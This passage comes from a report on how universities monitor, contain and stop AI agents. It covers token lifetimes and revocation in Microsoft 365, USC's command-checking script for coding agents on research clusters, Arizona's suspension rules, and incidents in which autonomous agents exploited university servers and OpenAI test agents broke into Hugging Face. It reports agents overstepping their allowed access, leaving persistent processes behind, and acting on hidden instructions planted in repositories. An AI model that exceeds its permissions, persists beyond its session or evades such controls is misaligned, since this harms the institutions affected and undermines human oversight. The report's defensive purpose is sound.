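The Exchange entry contained Graeber's name, the agent's number, the recipient and the subject. The network address it recorded belonged to Microsoft, so it did not show where the request came from. The log for Microsoft Graph, the interface to mail and files, contained the original network address and the agent's permissions. The sign-in log added the agent's name and the information Graeber needed to work out that the agent was acting for him. He could match the entries because they shared identifiers for the token and the request. Wharton's proposal does not require logs to include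 these identifiers.

The entry contains the setting "SaveToSentItems: false", which tells Exchange not to keep a copy of the email in the Sent folder. A user who followed Colorado State's advice to check sent mail after using OpenClaw would have missed it.

None of the three logs contains the user's request, so staff would still need the AI service's history to find out why the agent sent the email. Wagner advises faculty to preserve the session log after an unintended action. They should do this before deleting the connection or the agent.

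Staff may also have less time than they expect to collect the evidence. The table shows Microsoft's standard retention periods for the main licences.

| Log | What it adds to an investigation | How long Microsoft keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 audit log | Actions on mail and files | 180 days with A3, one year for mail, file and directory records with A5 |
| Entra sign-in log | Which agent obtained the token, and for whom | 7 days with free Entra, 30 days with the paid plans in A3 and A5 |
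| Microsoft Graph activity log | Each request, with its network address and permissions | Nothing unless the university exports it, then as long as the university chooses |

*M365 Entra Diagnostic Logging*, a set of unsigned technical notes, also gives the seven-day limit. If a student complains about an email 40 days after an agent sent it, a university with an A5 licence will still have the Exchange entry. Without exports, it will have lost the sign-in record and will never have had the Graph record. A more expensive licence does not solve this, so the university should set up exports for both logs before connecting its first agent.

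The university also has to update its alerts. Microsoft's sign-in logs identify agents with new values that existing monitoring rules do not recognise, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*. When an agent signs in on behalf of a user, the sign-in appears in the log for non-interactive sign-ins, where the user does not enter a password. An analyst who checks only interactive sign-ins would miss it.

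### Cutting off access

If staff notice that the receipts agent has emailed a stranger and the university decides to stop the agent, they may have to disable several things, because disabling one leaves others in place.

| What to cut | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The application's permission | New tokens with that permission | Current access tokens, and her ability to consent again |
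| The refresh token | Renewal of access | The current access token |
| The professor's login session | An agent in her browser | A connector's own tokens |
| The agent's identity and any user account | That agent's future sign-ins | Current access tokens and other agents from the blueprint |
| Tokens held by the AI service | The service's use of the connector | Data the service has already copied |

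A refresh token lets software obtain a new access token without another login. It lasts 90 days by default, or 24 hours for some web applications, and according to Microsoft, each use replaces it with a new one. An agent that runs every week could therefore keep its access for years after the professor has forgotten about it. Changing her password may not end that access, because refresh tokens held by an application on a vendor's server can survive the change.

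The AI service may hold its own credentials. An agent that uses an MCP connector needs two logins, one from the agent to the connector and one from the connector to the mailbox. South points out that MCP does not fully standardise the second login, so vendors handle it differently. Before approving a connector, a university should ask where the vendor stores the login tokens and how to delete them.

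The access token is the hardest to stop. According to Microsoft, it lasts between 60 and 90 minutes by default, 75 on average. The mail system normally accepts it until it expires, even if an administrator has since disabled the user's account.

Continuous access evaluation lets a service such as Exchange reject a token before it expires after certain events, including an administrator disabling an account or revoking its sessions. This allows Microsoft to issue tokens that last 24 to 28 hours. Both the agent's software and the destination system must support the feature. SharePoint and the web version of Outlook do, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023).

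An agent that takes one action every two seconds completes 1,800 an hour, which gives these totals:

| Token | Time it keeps working | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest lifetime an administrator can set | 10 minutes | 300 |
| Default | 60–90 minutes, 75 on average | 1,800–2,700, 2,250 on average |
| Continuous access evaluation, with no event to end it | 24–28 hours | 43,200–50,400 |
| Continuous access evaluation, after the university revokes the sessions | Up to about 15 minutes | Up to about 450 |

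In the first three rows, the count starts when Microsoft issues the token. If staff act at a random point in a default token's life, the agent has on average about half of that time left, enough for roughly 1,100 actions. In the last row, the count starts at revocation and covers the delay of up to 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for the revocation to reach its services.

Continuous access evaluation can therefore shorten or prolong an agent's access, depending on what the university revokes. Removing only the application's permission does not end a token early, so an agent with a 28-hour token might continue into the next day. Staff should first block the application and then revoke the professor's sessions. She will have to log in again, but the agent cannot use her new login to reconnect.

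Staff also need to know which kind of token the agent has. In Graeber's test, the sign-in log showed that the agent's token did not use continuous access evaluation. Microsoft had issued it at 15:21, about five minutes before the email. If it had the default lifetime, it would have kept working until some time between 16:21 and 16:51, even if staff had revoked everything else the moment the email went out. Between the email and the token's expiry, an agent at this speed could have taken another 1,640 to 2,540 actions.

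An administrator can set the lifetime of access tokens to between 10 minutes and one day, for all applications or for one service principal, but cannot shorten the lifetime of refresh tokens. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rules out extending access tokens beyond the default, because a stolen token that lasts eight hours could be used for that whole time. At one action every two seconds, that would allow 14,400 actions. A university that shortens the lifetime for an agent should check its logs to confirm that the mail tokens expire sooner.

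South suggests limiting the number of operations instead of relying on time alone. If the receipts job needs about 150 actions, a token that allows 200 would stop a runaway agent in less than seven minutes, even if nobody noticed it. Microsoft's lifetime setting counts only minutes, so a university would have to enforce this limit in the connector. The limit would also have to be set carefully, because in an unusually full mailbox the agent could reach it before finding all the professor's receipts.

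Once the tokens no longer work, staff should look for changes the agent left behind, such as forwarding rules, sharing links and altered files.

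## University of Southern California: checking each command on a research cluster

The Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) at the University of Southern California checks individual commands from AI agents just before they run. It has built these controls for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. A mailbox connector offers an agent a fixed list of actions, so a university can withhold the ones a task doesn't need. CARC checks commands instead because agents on a research computer work in a terminal, which has no such list, and the account that lets an agent edit code also lets it delete research data.

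### Shared computers and shared files

A cluster is a set of connected computers that many researchers share. They log in to a login node, a computer for editing files and preparing work, and submit demanding jobs to a scheduler called Slurm, which runs them on the compute nodes. According to CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), thousands of people share the file systems and a handful of login nodes on the Discovery and Endeavour clusters, and the members of each project share group storage.

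A doctoral student's agent can slow down hundreds of other users if it starts a simulation on a login node. According to a draft of LUMI's *AI agent guide*, written for a European supercomputer in Finland, when 100 people are active on one login node, each has roughly one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory, much less than a recent laptop. An agent can also cause trouble without computing anything, because tools that check job status in Slurm every few seconds can make the scheduler unresponsive for everyone. The draft mentions past accidents of this kind, without attributing them to AI agents, and adds that LUMI has temporarily blocked users until they could prove they had corrected their tools.

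Group storage creates a different problem because Unix file permissions, the usual access rules on a cluster, depend on a person's account and the groups it belongs to. Suppose the student's laboratory keeps its data in a folder that all eight members can change. Her agent runs under her account, so it can delete a colleague's results as easily as her own, and the file system can't distinguish her commands from the agent's. Whether deleted files can be recovered depends on where they were stored. At Purdue University, home directories have automatic snapshots but the fast scratch storage has no backup, according to *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* from the university's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing. LUMI does not back up any of its file systems.

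### Rules, settings and a script

CARC's controls have three layers. They are already in place on the login and compute nodes when a user starts either agent.

The first layer is a file of cluster rules that the model reads in every session. It explains what each file system is for, how login nodes differ from compute nodes, how to check a Slurm account before submitting a job, and which files to leave alone. This should prevent many accidental mistakes, since a model's general training won't include USC's storage quotas. But the file is only advice, as CARC acknowledges, and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can cross a limit it has recognised.

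Enforcement starts with the second layer, a fixed list of actions that the agent program allows, refuses or asks the user to approve. Only an administrator can change the files that hold this list, so a user can't loosen the rules in the supported program. CARC has also turned off bypass mode, in which an agent runs commands without asking for approval.

A fixed list can't account for context, since the same command may be fine on a compute node but disruptive on a login node. CARC's third layer is a script, precheck.sh, that runs before the agent's shell and file actions. It reads the command or file path, decides whether to block it, ask the user, or allow it, and records the decision in an audit log. Because the script runs outside the model, it checks the command regardless of why the model proposed it. If hidden text in a downloaded code repository causes the agent to try to delete another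 group's folder, the script still checks that command before it can run.

CARC gives these examples of how the second and third layers respond:

| Action the agent proposes | Response |
|---|---|
| Read a private SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers | Refuse |
| Change system files under /etc | Refuse |
| Start a parallel program, a Jupyter server or a MATLAB batch run on a login node | Block |
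| Run an ordinary Python script on a login node | Ask |
| Delete data in another group's directory | Block |
| Submit a Slurm job or upload code with git push | Ask |
| Read other credential files or shell startup files | Ask |
| Edit project files, or use routine git and module commands | Allow |

### Three commands

Suppose the student asks her agent to test a parallel simulation, and it proposes starting the program on the login node. The rules file contains advice against this, but the model may not follow it. The checking script detects both the program and the login node, blocks the command and returns an instruction to move the work into a Slurm job. An ordinary Python script is harder to classify because it might run for two seconds or twelve hours, so the student has to decide whether to allow it. CARC doesn't describe any further check after she approves it.

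Next, she asks the agent to free some disk space. It finds files that look old in a partner laboratory's directory, where she has write access for a joint project. Unix permissions would let the agent delete them, but CARC's script blocks the command. This is the right result, because the partner gave her access to add data and never expected her to delete files.

CARC describes this protection only for other groups' directories. It doesn't explain what happens when an agent tries to delete a colleague's folder within the student's own group, or how the script treats a researcher who belongs to two groups. A laboratory can itself reduce the risk to colleagues' folders by giving each member a folder that the others can read but not change. That limit would apply to every program, including those CARC hadn't installed.

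For the third command, the agent writes a Slurm script and proposes to submit it. CARC shows the student the script first, so she can check which account the job will charge, which part of the cluster it will use and what resources it requests. Slurm lets a user submit many similar tasks at once, so a single approval could start 1,000 tasks that each use 8 cores for 10 hours, or 80,000 core-hours in total.

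The student also has to read the rest of the job script. CARC's check runs before an action the agent proposes, but Slurm runs the job's commands later, without the agent, so catching a deletion on line 40 would depend on her. The agent could also bypass the check by accident if it wrote a deletion into a program called cleanup.py and then asked to run it. CARC's description mentions only the command and the path, so the check may never examine what cleanup.py does.

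The audit log has a similar limit. If the script returned "ask", the entry doesn't necessarily show whether the student agreed, and it can't show what the job did afterwards. CARC doesn't explain where it keeps the log, who reads it or whether the agent, which runs under the user's account, could alter it. Records from the scheduler would help, since the agent doesn't write them. Purdue routinely logs the contents of batch job scripts, according to RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*. That record also covers jobs from agents its staff don't know about.

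### Hundreds of invented commands and sixty live scenarios

CARC tested the script in two ways before relying on it. First, an automated program sent it hundreds of made-up tool calls and confirmed that it blocked, questioned or allowed each one as expected. The program never executed the commands, so the team could safely include the most destructive ones it could think of. Then, during a maintenance window, the team ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules based on the results.

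The first test shows that the script works as intended on the commands its developers had in mind. But there are many ways to delete a directory, and an agent may use one that isn't on their list. The live scenarios are closer to ordinary use because real agents chose the commands.

CARC has not published the scenarios, the number that went wrong before the adjustments, or any error rates. The sixty scenarios also cannot show how well the final rules handle new situations, because the team used those scenarios to improve the rules. Even a test on sixty new, independent scenarios with no mistakes would only rule out error rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence.

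CARC asks users to report anything that blocks legitimate work, which will help it find rules that are too strict. These reports are much less likely to reveal harmful commands that the script wrongly allows, because the user sees no message and may not notice the damage for months.

### A private copy of the agent

The main weakness, which CARC itself points out, is that its settings govern the supported version of Codex, but a user can install another copy. CARC concludes that a firm boundary across the cluster also needs network and credential controls. It refers readers to a GitHub repository for setup instructions, but its guide doesn't indicate whether Discovery and Endeavour already have these controls.

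In general, a network control could stop the cluster's computers from contacting a model provider except through a gateway that the university manages, and a credential control could keep the key to the model inside that gateway. A private copy of Codex on the cluster could not then reach its model. But an agent on the student's laptop could still connect to the provider and send commands to the cluster through her normal login.

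Purdue stopped using central settings for this reason. It used to publish a settings and permissions file for each of five agent programs and described the files as enforced on its clusters. According to RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, the centre changed its policy "after review and testing", because users install and configure their own programs and a system-wide file doesn't reliably control them. Purdue now supplies only files that describe each cluster and its rules. Warp users have to connect these files themselves, because Warp can't load a file from a remote computer. RCAC's *Shared Context* explains how to add a rule that tells the agent to read it.

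Purdue published no results from its testing either, so it is hard to say how often central settings failed there. USC's approach still seems worth copying where most people use the version their university installed, since it can stop an accident that a written rule would only discourage. A university should not rely on it to protect one group's data from another group's agent. File permissions, storage quotas and backups do that better because they don't depend on which program the user chose.

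In *Hello Computer*, a talk on Purdue's approach, Lentner (2026) also argues for strengthening existing protections instead of inventing new ones. For example, quotas and job limits can contain an agent that would otherwise use up a laboratory's computing budget within hours. His case is weaker for deleted files. He lists confirmation prompts and root-squash, a setting that stops an administrator of one computer from having the same powers over shared storage. Root-squash doesn't protect files that the student herself may delete, so only the prompt remains, and she may have turned that off in her own copy.

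Purdue also builds MCP servers for its clusters. RCAC's *MCP Servers* lists three prototypes, which cover work on the cluster, data transfers and searches of the centre's documentation. The first two run on the user's own computer with her login, and Purdue hosts only the documentation search. An agent using these servers can look up the student's actual storage quota instead of guessing. The servers don't narrow the agent's access as Wharton's proposed MCP layer would, because the cluster server includes a tool for running commands. As Lentner puts it, "If you can SSH, your agent can too". SSH is the usual way to log in to a cluster.

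### Sign-in and compute nodes at Harvard, containers at LUMI

Harvard's Kempner Institute tells users to keep agents off login nodes. The institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tells them to start the agent inside a Slurm job and gives an example with 4 cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a two-hour limit. After two hours, Slurm ends the job and the agent with it, even if the agent is a private copy with every safeguard disabled. But any separate jobs the agent has submitted would keep running. FASRC, the research computing group whose rules the institute follows, asks users only to limit the number of agents on login nodes.

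Users must also sign in through Harvard. FASRC considers it against university policy to use personal accounts or personal API keys, which give software direct access to a model, for work on the cluster. A laboratory could break this rule without noticing, because Claude Code may use an old key left in a student's startup file instead of her Harvard login. In print mode, which is meant for unattended runs, it always uses the key. The institute therefore tells users to leave the key unset and to check which organisation they have signed in to.

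CARC switches off bypass mode, whereas the institute forbids it in its instructions. For unattended work, CARC offers a mode that refuses anything that would need a person's approval. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* warns that agents can take actions the researcher did not intend, start large numbers of jobs, and modify or delete data.

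The published version of LUMI's *AI agent guide* makes users responsible for everything their agents do and limits how they may use an agent based on where it runs. A researcher may use an agent on her own workstation, where she keeps her SSH keys. She may not give a key to an agent on a vendor's servers, or let such an agent run commands through an MCP server on LUMI, because either would amount to sharing her access with a third party. The rule keeps login credentials out of systems that neither she nor LUMI can inspect.

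LUMI also advises users to run agents in a container, a closed-off environment where a program can access only certain files, and offers one prepared for coding agents. How well a container protects files depends on how the cluster configures it. Purdue automatically connects the user's home, group and scratch storage to every container and lets programs change the files there. A researcher who followed LUMI's advice at Purdue could believe her data were safe when the agent could delete all of them.

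### Research data sent to the model

Even with these measures, Claude Code and Codex normally send research content off campus. The agent program runs on the cluster, but the model runs in the provider's cloud and needs information for each step. According to CARC, this includes the user's prompt, relevant file contents, proposed changes to files, command output and error messages. The program doesn't upload the whole project at once, but it may send a good part of it over dozens of steps.

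Users may not realise what they are sending. Suppose the student asks why her program can't read a table of interview data. The error message includes the faulty row, which contains a participant's name, and the agent sends the message to the provider. Encryption protects the row in transit, but the provider still receives it. The checks that CARC describes would probably not prevent this, because the agent has only run an ordinary program on the student's own files. CARC asks users to think about what leaves the cluster and notes that the terms for keeping data and training on it depend on the provider and the account.

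Harvard's rule is clearer and much more restrictive. Cloud-based agents may access only Level 1 data (public or invented material) unless the user's school has a contract that covers more. The Kempner Institute classes most unpublished research code, data and results as Level 2. Without such a contract, a researcher could use a cloud-based agent on a published dataset but usually not on her own draft analysis.

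A university can avoid sending prompts to an outside provider by running the model itself. *Coding Agents*, from the University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing (CHPC), recommends several agents, including the open-source OpenCode. By default, OpenCode uses a free model that CHPC hosts on its own server. CHPC still keeps all coding agents out of its protected environment because they may send prompts, code or data to outside systems.

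The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* shows users how to run Claude Code with a model on the center's cluster. Its example uses Qwen3-8B, a small model that will probably handle difficult code less well than Anthropic's models. Each user needs a graphics processor for the session, and it sits idle while she reads the agent's answers. A shared server like Utah's wastes less processor time, because other researchers can use the model while one is reading.

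## University of Arizona: when staff may stop an agent

Running the model on campus keeps prompts away from outside providers, but the agent can still misuse the cluster, so staff need to know what they may stop. The University of Arizona's written rules ban most unattended agents from its research computers and let staff end an agent's work on suspicion, before anyone knows what its user intended. The rules are much less detailed about what should happen afterwards.

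### What Arizona allows

The University of Arizona generally requires a person to approve each action an agent takes on the cluster. The table lists the main rules from its *Agentic AI* web page, which summarises the full policy. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs.

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running language models and chatbots | Permitted |
| Coding assistant that suggests or edits code under supervision | Permitted |
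| Agent that runs commands the user has reviewed and approved | Permitted with restrictions |
| Agent that submits or operates jobs on its own | Prohibited |
| Unattended agent that controls commands, files or computing resources | Prohibited |
| Autonomous workflows that repeat until they reach a goal | Prohibited |
| Agent that starts or runs subagents on its own | Prohibited |
| Heavy agent activity on login nodes | Prohibited |
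| Unsupervised deletion and other high-impact operations | Prohibited |

A doctoral student at the University of Arizona breaks the university's rules if she asks an agent to fix her simulation, run it and keep trying until it works, even if the agent does no harm. Telling the agent to ask before deleting anything doesn't change this, because the university does not accept safeguards that exist only in a prompt.

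This is stricter than USC's approach, which lets an agent make routine edits without asking, and it removes much of the reason for using an agent. If the repair takes 150 commands, approving them at 10 seconds each will take the student 25 minutes, and she will probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

The rule is also hard to enforce because an approved command looks the same as an unapproved one in the cluster's list of running programs. Staff have to judge from behaviour, such as commands that arrive every few seconds at four in the morning.

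### From the alarm to the student's return

Suppose the student's agent keeps resubmitting a failing job, requesting more processors each time, and monitoring software raises an alarm at 23:10 on a Friday. The university's rules cover some of the steps that should follow.

Staff may stop an agent when its behaviour creates, or "reasonably appears likely to create", a risk to the system's availability, performance or security, to data or to other users. They may also stop an agent for breaking the rules or for behaving like a poorly supervised agent.

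The policy sets no threshold, such as a number of jobs per hour. An ordinary parameter search also chooses its next jobs from earlier results, without any language model, so staff could mistake permitted research for a banned agent. The university's web page requires only an apparent risk, while the enforcement section of the full policy first refers to action "necessary to protect" the systems, data or other users. A researcher whose job staff had stopped could reasonably ask which test applied.

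Research Computing, the office that runs the clusters, may stop an agent, but the policy doesn't specify which role within the office may do so or during what hours. If nobody looks at the alarm until 8:00 on Monday, the agent could run for almost 57 hours. At one job a minute, it could submit about 3,400 jobs in that time, unless the scheduler's own limits stopped it. The university should name someone on call who can act without first finding a manager, and decide whether monitoring software may act on that person's behalf.

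Arizona lists agents, processes, sessions and associated jobs among the things staff may suspend immediately, but not the user's account. Restrictions on a person's access come later, for "repeated or significant violations", under other university policies. An agent running on a student's laptop can therefore log in again seconds after staff end its session. Staff need a clear power to block a login for a few hours without treating the block as a punishment.

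Arizona acknowledges that agent activity can be hard to reconstruct and expects researchers to help investigate it, but its policy has no rule about what staff should save. Ending a process erases its memory, and many clusters delete a job's temporary files when the job finishes. Staff should therefore copy the list of running processes, the job scripts, any scheduled tasks and the agent's record of its session before they delete anything. If the agent is destroying files, they should pause it before copying anything, which stops the deletion and keeps its memory available.

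After stepping in, Research Computing contacts the user "when practical". The policy doesn't mention telling the lead researcher or colleagues whose files the agent changed. Those colleagues may need to know sooner than the user does, since they could be analysing damaged data without realising it.

Staff contact the user to find the cause and agree on a correction. The policy gives no deadline for this and no route of appeal, so the office that stopped the work also judges whether it was right to stop it. The university's other policies may allow an appeal, but the user would have to find out how to make one. A faculty member from outside the computing office could review disputed cases.

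Arizona sets no conditions for restoring access. It could reasonably wait until the student can explain what she asked the agent to do, staff have found everything it left running, and she has fixed the cause of the problem, perhaps by limiting job submissions. It could restore her own login before letting her use the agent again.

The policy also has no effective date and no procedure for exceptions, so a researcher who studies autonomous agents has no stated way to ask for permission. Colorado State and Helsinki both provide one for OpenClaw.

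### Work that outlives the session

If staff end only the agent's session, much of its work can continue. Clusters are designed to let users submit a long calculation and log out while it runs, and an agent can do the same.

| What the agent may leave | Why it continues | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued and running jobs | The scheduler runs them without the user's session | Hold or cancel them |
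| Scheduled tasks | The system starts them at set times | Disable them on every computer where the user can create them |
| Background processes | They can run detached from the terminal | Search for them on every node the account has used |
| Subagents | They are separate programs, sometimes on another computer | Stop them and block their logins |
| Changed startup files | They take effect when the user next logs in or opens a program | Compare them with a backup |

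Staff should first block new logins and job submissions, then hold the queue, and only then look for processes and scheduled tasks. If they cancel the student's jobs first, an agent that is still running may treat this as another failure and resubmit them. Blocking logins doesn't close connections that are already open. Staff should also check again after a few minutes, because a job can submit the next one just before it ends.

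An agent can leave programs running without an attack, as Ash did when it started two endless background programs in Shapira and colleagues' test. An attacker may also do this deliberately. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intruder on a decoy server that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had set up to study attacks. The intruder took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, opened a second connection and created scheduled tasks to keep its access. Amazon has moderate confidence that it was an autonomous AI agent.

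Staff also have to work out which jobs belong to the agent. The student may have three calculations of her own in the queue, under the same name as the agent's jobs. Arizona's power covers jobs "associated" with the agent, but the scheduler's records may not show who or what typed the command. USC's log of each checked command would help. A university could also set its supported agent program to add a comment to every job it submits, which Slurm allows. A job without the comment could still come from a private copy of the agent.

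Stopping everything on the cluster does not cancel any cloud tokens the agent holds, so staff must revoke those separately.

### Suspension rules written for people

Many research computing centres already have rules for suspending disruptive users. Most of the rules below don't address agents directly, although Syracuse has added a paragraph about them.

| University | First response | If it continues | Contact and return |
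|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State | Staff interrupt jobs and suspend accounts | Permanent loss of access, possible discipline | Staff try to reach the user afterwards |
| Virginia Tech | Staff or software may end jobs without warning | Formal warnings, then suspension or revocation | The lead researcher may hear of major violations |
| Syracuse | Staff will probably shut down a disruptive process | Temporary suspension in extreme cases | Suspended users can write to a contact address |
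| Wyoming, archived rule | Staff end the task and warn its owner | Suspension of access | The lead researcher must ask in writing for access to return |

Michigan State University's *Acceptable Use Policy and Guidelines* would deal best with an agent on a student's laptop, because staff can suspend the account at once, though the student also loses access to her own work. The policy also allows the university to penalise a whole project group for continued abuse. That gives a professor a reason to supervise the group's agents, but also gives the student's colleagues a reason to keep quiet about an accident.

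Warnings work poorly for agents because the user may not read them in time to intervene. Under Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy*, resubmitting a problematic job can lead to repeated termination, and users who repeatedly ignore the rules receive formal warnings before suspension. An agent that resubmits a job every minute while a student sleeps for eight hours will break the rule 480 times before she reads the first message. It would be fairer to stop the agent after the first few attempts and count all of them as one incident until she has had a chance to respond.

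Syracuse University's *Research Computing Good Neighbor Policy* has a simpler rule, which lets staff suspend the account behind a disruption "whether a person or a program caused it". Staff therefore don't need to prove that an agent was involved, which is an advantage over the parts of Arizona's policy that require staff to recognise one. But Syracuse's policy mentions suspension only for repeated disruption in extreme cases, so it is unclear whether an agent that deletes one important folder would qualify.

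The archived version of the University of Wyoming's *ARCC HPC Policies* has the clearest condition for restoring access. The lead researcher must send a written request to the director of the computing centre. This ensures that someone senior knows about the problem, but the request doesn't have to explain what went wrong or how the group has fixed it. If the lead researcher is away on fieldwork, a student may have to wait for weeks. For agents, the university could accept a request from a deputy and require it to explain the cause.

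### Eleven minutes at a university in East Asia

All these rules depend on a person or program acting in time. In November 2026, Amazon reported an attack that suggests a person may often be too late. According to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026), the attacker, whom Amazon links to China, targeted universities in East Asia using Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents. The attacker supplied network addresses and told the agents to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a server, and the agents chose the steps themselves.

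The agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. They went from mapping the program's interface to writing files on a university server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they added malicious code to a file that Python loads whenever it starts, and then made the server start Python. This gave them root access, or full control of the machine, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). Closing only the agents' connection would have left the malicious file in place.

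CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer for integrated security, wrote that such an agent finishes faster than many security teams can assess an alert by hand. A technician who took half an hour to respond would have been too late to prevent the first file from being written, but she might still have prevented the takeover, depending on when the later session began.

The 11 minutes also exclude many conspicuous failures. The agents spent about 16 hours on one database without success, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, roughly 80 a minute. A simple limit on failed logins could have caught the password guessing without anyone having to judge whether the visitor was an AI agent.

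It is unclear how much warning the university had before it lost its server. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that the database attack and the password attempts happened at two different universities. Basic precautions would have helped with or without a warning. MONAI Label's developers advise users not to expose the server to untrusted networks, to require a login and to run the program without administrator rights.

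Amazon's report is evidence of how quickly harm can happen, but not of how often a researcher's own agent will cause it. The attackers wanted to break in, whereas the student's agent already has a valid login and may only have misunderstood her. Its mistake could take less than 11 minutes, since one command can delete a shared folder. Submitting too many jobs is less urgent because, if staff take an hour to notice, the main loss is usually computing time.

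### The cost of a false alarm

Automatic suspension can also destroy legitimate work. Suppose a calculation has used 64 processor cores for 13 days when a detector mistakes it for an agent's work and ends it. If the program hasn't saved its progress, the laboratory loses almost 20,000 core-hours. If it saves every six hours, the loss is at most 384 core-hours. A university should therefore help researchers save their progress before it turns on automatic suspension.

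Losing a login can be just as serious. A researcher locked out just before a grant deadline could miss it, even if her access is restored an hour later. An outsider could cause the suspension on purpose by hiding instructions in a code repository that make her agent attempt something forbidden. Stopping the agent would be right, but locking her whole account would help the attacker disrupt her work.

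Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* describes security teams overwhelmed by unreliable alerts, who may shut down working systems or miss a real intrusion.

The choice depends on how likely an alarm is to be correct and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is correct, *H* the harm that immediate action would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping legitimate work. Automatic action is worthwhile on average if

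*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real incident would delay researchers by 1,000 hours and wrongly ending a two-week calculation would delay them by 336 hours. Automatic termination then makes sense only if more than 25% of alarms are correct. If software can instead pause the calculation, delaying it by two hours, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A university can therefore accept far more false alarms if it can undo the first response.

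### Automatic pause, then a person's decision

A cluster already has some of the tools for a reversible response. Slurm lets administrators keep a queued job from starting, or suspend a running job and resume it later. Monitoring software could use these functions as soon as it raises an alarm, and a staff member could then decide whether to release the job, keep it paused or cancel it.

A paused job still occupies memory, and a program that runs across many computers may fail if its connections time out during the pause. The software should therefore match its response to the alarm. If an agent floods the queue, the software can block new submissions and leave older calculations running, since those are unlikely to be the cause. If an agent starts deleting another group's files, the software should immediately pause that process and block the agent's access.

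This fits Amazon's advice, reported by Mynavi News, that automated responses should start from high-confidence detections and that people should supervise the results instead of approving every step. Amazon has an interest in this advice because it sells automated response tools. Its Continuum service can isolate resources and quarantine credentials during an attack, according to Clubic. If a person has to approve a response, the service proposes the steps, and customers can give it more autonomy over time. The threat-response feature was in preview when it was announced on 1 December. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* also promotes the company's own defence product and claims that defending at human speed "isn't feasible".

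That claim is too broad for a research cluster. A person may be too slow to stop a deletion but should still decide whether a 13-day calculation ends. That requires someone to be available. If a job is paused automatically on Friday night and nobody reviews it before the student's deadline on Sunday, the pause is little better than a cancellation. The university could promise a review within two hours and give her a number to call if her deadline is sooner.

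The notice to the student should list what the software paused and why, and explain how to dispute the pause. Her reply should not release the agent automatically, because an agent with access to her mailbox could write that reply itself. Staff could call her instead.

A university can test most of this without risking anyone's research. For one term, the software could record what it would have paused without pausing anything, and staff could check how many of those alarms were false. They could then run a harmless test agent that leaves behind a queued job, a scheduled task, a background process and a subagent, and measure the time from the alarm until the last of these stops. At least one test should start late on a Friday.

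## Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal: tracing the agent and telling the institution

The University of Arizona can stop an agent on its cluster because it runs the cluster. In two incidents in 2026, agents run by OpenAI entered other organisations' systems. In June, one got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare health insurance scheme. In July, a much larger group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed an intruder but didn't know whose it was, and Services Australia was unaware of the June incident until OpenAI wrote to it.

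Neither organisation is a university, and both incidents involved internal OpenAI agents without the safeguards of the company's public products, so they are poor evidence of how often a professor's agent would do the same. The difficulty of tracing an agent and telling the right people is much more relevant to universities, which run data repositories and ageing web portals that strangers' agents can visit. A doctoral student's agent could also enter someone else's repository or portal.

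### Nine days from the attack to its source

The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking a security test inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

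On 19 July, an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network led its staff to the test. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they warned Hugging Face. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

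Hugging Face couldn't say who was responsible when it announced its break-in, but the announcement probably helped. OpenAI's staff already knew about the break-in when they found the credentials. A university that waits to identify an intruder before telling anyone may be withholding information that the intruder's operator needs to identify it.

The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, so the login records could have led investigators to people who had nothing to do with the attack. If a university finds a student's leaked credential in similar records, it should treat the student as a possible victim before opening a disciplinary case.

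### Facts that only OpenAI's records held

Hugging Face's staff could learn a good deal from their own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But the staff needed OpenAI's records to answer several basic questions.

| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
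|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach at Hugging Face? | Yes | Yes, from the agents' activity |
| Who ran it? | Clues, such as a server name | Yes |
| What was its assigned task? | Some evidence, from its behaviour | Yes |
| Which models took part, and with which safeguards? | No | Yes |
| How many agents took part, and how did they coordinate? | No | Yes |

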